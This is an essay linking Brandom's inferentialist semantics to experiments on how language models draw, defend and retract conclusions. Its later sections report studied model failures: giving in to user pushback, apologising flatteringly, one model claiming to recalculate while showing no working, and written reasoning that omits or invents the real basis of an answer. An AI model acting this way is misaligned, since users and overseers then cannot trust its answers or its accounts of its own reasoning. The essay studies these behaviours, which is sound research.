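In *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom claimed that his incompatibility semantics shows how a theory can do without compositionality and still explain how people understand new sentences. An animal's weighing half a ton is compatible with its being a pet, since it may be a horse, and with its being a fish, since it may be a shark, but not, for all practical purposes, with its being a pet fish. So knowing what "it's a pet" and "it's a fish" each exclude doesn't tell you what they exclude together, and the theory is not compositional. But if you know, for every *set* of simple sentences, whether its members are compatible, Brandom's rules are supposed to let you compute what every sentence built from them with "and" and "not" excludes. This is what he means by calling the theory recursive.

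Brandom gives up the idea that a speaker could learn words one at a time and then combine them. To apply his rules, a speaker needs the whole simpler part of the language at once, including which combinations of claims are incompatible, and that is a lot for a child to learn. Brandom can reply that his theory describes the contents of sentences, not the order in which anyone learns them. But compositionality was attractive largely because it explained how people with limited experience can understand so much.

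The recursion also needs an extra assumption. *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics* (Fermüller and Hafner, 2022) shows this with a language that has only two sentences, "It is raining in Vienna" and "It is raining in New York". The two are compatible, so neither excludes anything. Brandom's definition says that one sentence entails another if it excludes everything the other excludes, so each entails the other. Now add "It is not raining in Vienna". His basic rules don't determine whether this is compatible with rain in New York. To settle such cases, he assumes that new sentences preserve the old entailments. Since rain in New York entailed rain in Vienna, it now has to exclude "It is not raining in Vienna", which is absurd.

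Fermüller and Hafner think recursion doesn't justify accepting this. The absurd result does depend on how little the language can express. If the language had also contained "the streets of Vienna are dry" and "the streets of New York are dry", neither claim about rain would have entailed the other, and the new sentence would have caused no trouble. But that means "not" works properly only in a language that already has other ways of ruling out each claim.

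### Inference before content?

Brandom models his account of concepts on the rules for logical words. The rule for "and" is that anyone committed to P and to Q is committed to "P and Q", and vice versa. Fodor and Lepore point out that this rule contains the word "and". If having the concept means knowing the rule, nobody could acquire the concept without already having it.

Inferentialists can avoid this circularity by requiring a speaker only to act in accordance with the rule, not to state it. But behaviour that fits one rule also fits every equivalent rule. Someone who always infers correctly with "and" also conforms to the rule that nobody who accepts "P and Q" may reject either part, and to countless more complicated rules. Fodor and Lepore conclude that inferentialists must choose between a circular account and one that leaves open which rule the speaker has grasped.

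An inferentialist can reasonably refuse to choose between equivalent rules for "and". If the rules describe the same inferential role, and that role is the content, it doesn't matter which rule we write down. The dilemma is a problem for people who think that having a concept is knowing a particular definition.

A deeper form of the charge concerns inferring itself. Wittgenstein's example of the pupil shows that conforming to a pattern isn't enough, so Brandom adds that speakers treat one another's moves as right or wrong. But treating a move as wrong seems to be a state with content. *Brandom's Burdens* describes the know-how he appeals to as "up to its ears in intentionality", and adds that he is well aware of this. He doesn't offer to explain content in norm-free terms, or to build representation out of inferences that represent nothing, so he can fairly say that he never attempted the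 reduction that would be circular. But he also doesn't explain how norms arose in a world that once had none, and his account gives an engineer no purely behavioural test of whether a machine has joined a normative practice.

Fodor and Lepore argue that if thoughts get their content from public language, we must be able to describe how a child learns her first language without mentioning anything she believes, notices or guesses. They say that Brandom never takes up this challenge, and that Wittgenstein, whose idea of training he adopts, didn't explain how a child with no mind to begin with could learn anything from being trained. An easy answer would be that the child has a mind from the start, with some content that doesn't come from language.

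### Ants on stilts

There is good evidence for content of that kind. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food and then run straight back to the nest. When researchers catch an ant at the food and release it somewhere else, it runs in the direction, and for about the distance, that would have taken it home from the food, and then starts searching for the nest. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk ten metres from their nest to a feeder, and then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts and shortened others'. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about 50% too far, and those with shortened legs stopped well short. Ants that also made the outward trip on altered legs got the distance about right, which suggests that they measure distance by their steps.

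Infants distinguish numbers before they can talk. In 2000 Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-olds pictures of eight dots until they lost interest, and then showed them pictures of eight and sixteen. The infants looked longer at sixteen, and other infants who saw sixteen first looked longer at eight. The experimenters varied the size and arrangement of the dots so that the infants couldn't rely on how much of the picture the dots covered. Infants of this age didn't distinguish eight from twelve, which suggests a rough sense of number that depends on ratios. Other laboratories have found much the same. Findings that infants keep track of other people's false beliefs have been harder to replicate.

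Brandom's parrot and a thermometer respond to what is in front of them. The ant seems to do more. It combines the turns and steps of a long trip into one record of where the nest is, uses that record when the nest is out of sight, and gets lost when the record is wrong. But no other ant holds it to any commitment, and its record isn't a reason for or against any claim.

Ruth Millikan's theory suits the ant much better. Ants still make such records because the records guided their ancestors home when they corresponded to the nest's position. So the record is supposed to correspond to that position, and it is wrong when somebody has moved the ant. In *The father, the son, and the daughter* (2008), Millikan traces her position and Brandom's to the same teacher, Sellars. Brandom follows Sellars in getting the norms of language from social practice. Millikan gives more weight to picturing, the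 relation between Sellars's robot tape and the robot's surroundings, and finds hints in Sellars that norms might come from evolution instead. If norms can come from evolution, Brandom was wrong to look only to communities for the difference between right and wrong representation.

Brandom can reply that he wasn't looking for that difference in general. In a later account of his project, he describes his topic as the conceptual, which he separates from "other sorts of contentfulness". The ant's record may have content of another sort, but the ant doesn't apply the concept *nest*, because nothing it does counts as giving a reason.

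This reply is fair, since few people would say that ants make claims, but it leaves open how the two sorts of content fit together in a person. *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature* identifies fitting a naturalistic theory of animal representation into a normative account of concepts as one of the main tasks left by Sellars's philosophy. Number shows why this matters. If children draw on their early sense of quantity when they learn the word "eight", then something non-linguistic helps to explain how they came to have the concept, even if the concept's content depends on counting and arithmetic. This would give Brandom an answer to how a child without language can learn one. Fodor and Lepore would say that it also concedes their point, since some content comes before language. In reply, Brandom has to insist that the infant's state isn't yet the thought that there are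 eight dots.

### Could two models mean the same?

If human representation has a layer that needs a theory like Millikan's, an inferential account shared with machines can cover at most the layer above it. Ann and a language model might both be committed to the claim that eight is more than six, and a scorekeeper could treat the two commitments alike. It wouldn't follow that the model has anything like the sense of quantity that Ann had at six months. The model might have other internal states whose functions come from training rather than evolution, but Brandom's theory isn't about those.

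Holism also arises for machines. Suppose one company trains a model mostly on chemistry papers and another trains a different network mostly on novels. Whether both could have the concept *copper* depends on what sharing a concept requires:

| Standard | What the two models would have to share | Could they share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical inferential role | Every inference involving "copper" | Almost certainly not, but neither could two people |
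| Similar inferential role | Enough of those inferences | Yes, if someone can say which inferences count and for how much |
| Brandom's norms | The public norm for "copper" | Yes, whatever their beliefs, but only if norms bind models at all |
| Millikan's functions | Internal states with the same job | Yes, even if the states have nothing else in common |
| Structural resemblance | The same arrangement of related states | To some degree, though part of any match may be due to chance |
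| Fodor and Lepore's link to the world | A suitable connection between "copper" and copper | Only if a connection that runs through human writers is suitable |

Fodor and Lepore's complaint about similarity also applies to the two models. If the models give the same answers to 950 of a thousand questions about copper, this shows that they mean the same by "copper" only if they also mean the same by "metal", "melt" and "wire". But both learned these words from people who were mostly talking to one another in the same language, so it is more reasonable to start by matching their vocabularies word for word than it would be with two unrelated codes.

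Brandom's idea of moving between perspectives suggests a better way to compare two models than counting the answers they share. Suppose one model gives copper's melting point as 1083.4°C, the other gives it as 1084.6°C, and somebody heats a copper coin to 1084°C. The second model should be able to work out that the first will predict that the coin melts, while concluding from its own figure that the coin will stay solid. If each model can reliably do this for the other, they can disagree about one metal as Ann and Ben disagreed about one mushroom, even though they don't accept all the same inferences.

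## What experiments show about how models reason and revise

On Brandom's account, speakers show that they grasp a concept by what they do with claims, so researchers can turn much of the account into tests. They can't see a model undertake a commitment, but they can check whether it behaves like someone who has undertaken one.

| What a speaker has to do | How to test a model |
|---|---|
| Draw material consequences | Give it a premise and ask what follows |
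| Reject incompatible claims | Ask about two claims that exclude each other |
| Withdraw a conclusion when necessary | Add a fact that defeats it, or take back the evidence for it |
| Ignore irrelevant additions | Add a fact that makes no difference |
| Stand by a claim or retract it | Dispute the answer, with or without a reason |
| Give reasons that matter | Change the reason and see whether the answer changes |

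Old results are a poor guide here. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models then couldn't answer when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. But models could reverse such a fact when it appeared in the conversation, so the failure was in recalling what they had learned in training. Most of the tests below put the premises in the conversation, and current models make much harder inferences from premises given that way.

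### Rules with exceptions

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on twenty patterns of reasoning with sentences like "birds fly", which we accept even though penguins don't fly. Given that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, a model should conclude that Tweety flies. Adding that Tweety is a sparrow, or that whales swim, should not change that conclusion. Given that Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans aren't, a model should draw no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

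Several of the best models did very well, but most of the 28 either took "birds fly" to mean that all birds fly, or failed to distinguish what follows for certain from what normally follows. For Brandom this is a serious confusion, because these models treat inferences that preserve only entitlement, such as the sailors' rule about red skies, as if they preserved commitment.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the models against experts' judgements, which ordinary people don't always share. Suppose heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red, and one heavy block isn't on the table. The experts still conclude that it is red, but people are often reluctant to apply one rule to something they know breaks another.

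The best scores support the view that models meet the inferential standard, but a model may know examples such as Tweety from textbooks. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, avoided this problem by using invented words such as "Kitylu". They gave nine models 900 conversations in which facts arrived one at a time, and asked after each fact whether a certain conclusion followed. On problems with default rules, GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning withdrew a conclusion it had just accepted only 3.5% of the time when a new fact defeated it, but was right about 97% of the time when the new fact supported it.

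Without extended reasoning, the open model Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones, but extended reasoning cut the gap to under one point. So the failure to withdraw conclusions isn't a fixed limit of such networks. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test people, but psychologists have long known that people also favour evidence for what they already believe.

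GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but it withdrew the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. The rules of these problems made the defeating facts decisive, so the model was no longer entitled to the conclusions it kept. Without such rules, a person can consistently think that a conclusion is weaker but still good enough.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, test more directly whether models treat incompatible claims as incompatible. They gave models 240 short stories about moral choices and asked in some runs whether the action was wrong, and in others whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these questions. The models departed from this by at most 6.6 percentage points when nobody disagreed with them. But when a user firmly asserted the opposite verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 26.4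 points towards answering "no" to both. The first result favours the view that models grasp what claims exclude. The second counts against it, although the two denials came from separate conversations, so it isn't obvious that a single speaker made both.

Irrelevant facts rarely misled the better models. In Sadhu and colleagues' problems about branching family trees of categories, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after more than a third of the irrelevant facts, but GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. GPT-5.1's stability doesn't just reflect a reluctance to change answers, because it withdrew defeated conclusions much more often on these problems than on the ones about default rules. Still, each conversation contained only a short list of facts, while the speaker in Brandom's updating argument has to ignore more facts than any test could include.

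### Losing one reason and keeping the claim

Suppose Ann believes that a mushroom is safe because Dora told her so and because she looked it up in a good field guide. If Dora takes back what she said, Ann still has the guide as a reason for her belief. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether models can handle cases like this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. In a typical problem, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. A had 7 points, B had 9 and C had 5, and B had priority. All ten open models chose B. The user then withdrew the statement that B had priority. The correct answer was still B, because B had the most points.

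When withdrawing a reason left the answer unchanged, the models were right only 46.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% when it changed the answer. Many of them seem to have given up the conclusion because one reason for it was withdrawn. Letting them write a short explanation before answering raised accuracy on the unchanged cases to 74.5%, but telling them to consider the remaining evidence helped much less.

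These models were too quick to give up a conclusion, whereas GPT-5.1 was too slow. This may be because an instruction to withdraw something sounds like an objection, while a new fact about Kitylus doesn't. If so, the models are responding partly to the tone of a message instead of to what it supports, as critics of the inferential view would expect. But Park and colleagues tested fairly small models, and the improvement with written reasoning suggests that these models have some ability to respond to what a message supports.

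People tend to make the opposite mistake. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues gave students high or low scores for distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then later explained that they had made the scores up. The students still rated their own ability as if the scores had been real.

### Pushback

Brandom's account doesn't require a speaker to give way when a user replies "I don't think that's right". The user has offered no reason and no rival answer, so the speaker need do little more than check. A user who proposes a different answer has made a claim and is entitled to it by default, so the speaker should give it some weight, since never giving way would be as bad a way of keeping score as always doing so.

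Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, calculated how much weight such a claim deserves. Suppose a model is 80% confident of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends A, the only alternative. The model's confidence in B should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

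so it should still choose B. The models they tested, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, reacted too strongly to opposing advice. They could also be stubborn. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer in the conversation, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". People also tend to favour an option because they chose it. This is at least a little like being committed to a claim, although it might only be a habit of continuing a text consistently.

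Models often sound as if they are conceding when they aren't. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies to challenges from 14 models. The replies apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side 85% of the time, yet they kept the original claim 65% of the time. Even most of the replies that explicitly apologised kept the claim. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A scorekeeper should therefore ignore the apology and check whether the model still makes the claim. But we can't tell from these figures which model behaved best, because Alnasser and colleagues didn't score whether the original claims were true.

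#### Correcting a mistake or caving in

Huang and Zhang tried to separate good changes of mind from bad ones. They ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave a model a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then compared the result with a replay that left out the pushback. Six models also did arithmetic problems, following a small program through many rounds to decide whether a number ended up above a threshold. These problems have right answers, so one can tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or just giving in to the pushback.

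When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did the sum again. Without pushback, 15% of its replies showed working. With most of the civil challenges, 70% to 91% did, and the great majority of those replies reached the correct conclusion. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated a contrary opinion. In one case, it had worked through 54 rounds correctly, but after the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no working, and gave a new, wrong number.

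A simple count of changed answers would treat Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as alike, but a scorekeeper would distinguish them. Sonnet 4.6 did what Brandom expects of a speaker whose claim is challenged, whereas Haiku 4.5 only appeared to. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its verdicts on the moral stories at all. This may reflect admirable firmness or a failure to consider other people's opinions, and the experiment can't determine which because it didn't treat any verdict as correct.

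A model also needs room to reconsider. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If *a* is the share of questions a model gets right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers it then corrects, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, the challenge changes its accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

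With replies of up to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% accuracy, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The formula gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut its replies off at 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its mistakes and its accuracy fell slightly. This illustrates Millière and Buckner's general point that a failure on a test may come from something other than a lack of the ability being tested.

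*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) seems at first to contradict Lee. Tran took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice. Asking again fixed two answers, and starting a new chat fixed none. Giving the model the correct answer fixed at least three quarters, depending on the wording, but giving it plausible wrong answers also replaced many correct ones. Asking again probably helped so little because one can redo a sum or reconsider four options, but thinking harder can't supply a name one never learned. On such questions both people and models depend on what others tell them, and it is hard to know whom to believe.

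Models, like people, can also mistake bad arguments for good ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions reduced performance by 34% on average when they came with a plausible justification, compared with 11% and 7% when they were presented in other ways. A mere reflex to disagreement is unlikely to explain this, since the justification accounted for most of the drop.

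#### Would people hold out?

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors about 32% of the time. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve open models a text version of this task and eight other sets of questions. Each question came with seven wrong answers from supposed participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% when they reasoned first. The comparison is rough, because Asch's participants could see the lines and had to speak in front of other people, but it doesn't support the idea that models are unusually likely to conform.

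Models do differ from people in how they respond to an ally. When one of Asch's actors gave the right answer, conformity fell to about 5.5%. When the wrong majority belonged to a model's own group, a correct ally from the same group barely lowered the rate, from 16.7% to 16.4%. People seem to take an ally as permission to trust their own eyes, while a model may just be responding to how many others give each answer.

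People also sometimes abandon claims they are supposed to defend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people trying to persuade somebody conceded in 39 of 614 conversations, more often than any language model in the same role.

So the way models respond to pushback doesn't support a single view of all language models. Haiku 4.5 fits the critics' description of a system that produces the words of a retraction without having anything to retract, but that description fits Sonnet 4.6's recalculations much less well, at least in arithmetic.

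### Do the stated reasons matter?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text doesn't always explain the answer, and sometimes it even contradicts it. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked Qwen3-32B where in the throat tonsillar tissue is commonly found. It chose the right option, C. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that the answer was C, but then gave D as its answer.

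Li and colleagues put eight such challenges to the model on each of 700 general-knowledge questions. With reasoning switched on, it changed a right answer to a wrong one on 12.0% of questions, and in about half of these its reasoning still supported the right answer when it did so. Without reasoning, it changed its answer on 30.1%, and its explanation then rarely supported the right one. Reasoning therefore made the model less likely to change its answer but introduced a new kind of failure, in which the answer contradicts the reasoning. Brandom's scorekeeper would hold the model to D, because it asserted D. Someone who thinks that content lies in a network's internal states would be more interested in the evidence for C. In 84% of such mismatches, the letter of the right answer, here C, was still the network's most probable next letter when the reasoning ended.

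More often the written reasoning fits the answer but leaves out what caused it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time, even though they are generally more faithful than other models. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a plausible chain of reasoning to fit an answer somebody had given it.

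People do this too. In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and denied that its position had influenced them.

Brandom doesn't require a reason to be the cause of a claim. If Ann blurts out that a mushroom is a chanterelle and only afterwards notices the blunt ridges, the ridges still entitle her to what she said. An explanation invented afterwards can therefore be a good justification. But Ann has to treat it as one, which means giving up the claim if Ben shows her that the ridges are really gills and she has nothing else to go on. If she keeps the claim anyway, the ridges were never her reason in any sense that matters to a scorekeeper.

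This suggests a better test of an explanation than whether it describes the model's inner workings. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, proposes changing the factor that a model cited as decisive in its reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) usefully adds that the altered step should imply a particular new answer, and that the model passes only if it switches to that answer. More mistakes aren't enough, since any interference might cause them.

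Huang and Zhang ran a similar experiment on Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic. They put worked solutions into the conversation as if the model had written them, some correct and some with an error in one round, then had a user challenge the answer. The model abandoned the correct solution in 6% and 4% of its replies to two such challenges, and the faulty one in 57% and 38%. So it could often tell good working from bad. But faulty working still protected the wrong answer somewhat, because the model more often corrected a wrong answer that came with no working. When they repeated the experiment on new problems, it wasn't clear that correct working still gave extra protection.

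Moral reasons had much less effect. Giving a model an explanation for its verdict made it only slightly firmer under pressure, and much of that effect remained when Huang and Zhang replaced the explanation with text of the same length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument. Models therefore seem to respond more to the appearance of reasoning than to the reasons themselves, which is some of the best evidence for the view that they imitate giving reasons.

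The difference between arithmetic and morals fits a wider pattern. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it, and may be only a performance when the model has already reached an answer. Similarly, people usually need paper to multiply two long numbers, but few need it to decide that they dislike somebody.

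### A proof nobody had found

In December 2026 *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, that Anthropic had posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (and more than one), every operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. In an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, there may be no such line. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on a separable space of this kind (separability rules out the very largest ones) still maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The article explains that the paper proves the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal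 Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The model can't have copied the answer, since nobody had one. A proof like this also requires a long series of correct inferences using words such as "bounded" and "closed", and one bad step can ruin it. If having a mathematical concept means mastering its inferential role, it is hard to imagine better evidence that a model has one. People have never seen a Hilbert space either, so it doesn't matter that the model hasn't. Brandom finds it plausible that relations between claims are enough for some of mathematics.

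But a valid step in a proof stays valid whatever one adds to the premises. The inference that a struck match will light fails if we add that there is no oxygen. Brandom thought inferences like this would be hard for machines, and a finished proof contains none of them.

Finding the proof may have required revising judgements along the way. Mathematicians constantly judge that one construction looks promising and another looks hopeless, and they have to drop these judgements when they turn out to be wrong. A model that finds a new proof probably does something similar. However, a system with a proof checker could follow a thousand bad ideas, see that each one failed, and publish only the one that worked. Somebody who asks a model whether a mushroom is safe gets one answer and has no checker. The proof therefore strongly supports the view that models can reason with concepts, but we still need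 experiments like Sadhu and colleagues' to find out how well models handle exceptions.

### Why good results might not be enough

Philosophers who think that a speaker needs normative standing can accept all these results. They will point out that the experiments measure only regularities, and that people supplied the standard of correctness in each case. Kirkpatrick and Sterken took it from experts, and Sadhu and colleagues took it from a formal theory of inheritance. Each of Huang and Zhang's replays was also a separate request, so when Haiku 4.5 dropped a correct answer in one, this had no consequences for it in the next. Searle could also accept the results, since a good enough rulebook would let the man in his Chinese room pass every test.

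The human results give these critics another argument. Asch's participants agreed with obvious falsehoods, Ross's students kept beliefs after the evidence for them was discredited, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Yet nobody concluded that these people weren't making claims. If people can fail such tests and keep their standing as speakers, something besides passing them must be able to give a speaker that standing.

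A defender of the models can answer that people fail these tests only some of the time. Someone who never withdrew a conclusion and never noticed a contradiction would soon stop counting as a speaker, so being a speaker must require some of this ability, even if it isn't sufficient. The experiments can help people decide which models it makes sense to hold to their claims. Holding a model to its arithmetic would be pointless if it drops a correct answer whenever a user expresses doubt, but would make much more sense if it redoes the calculation.
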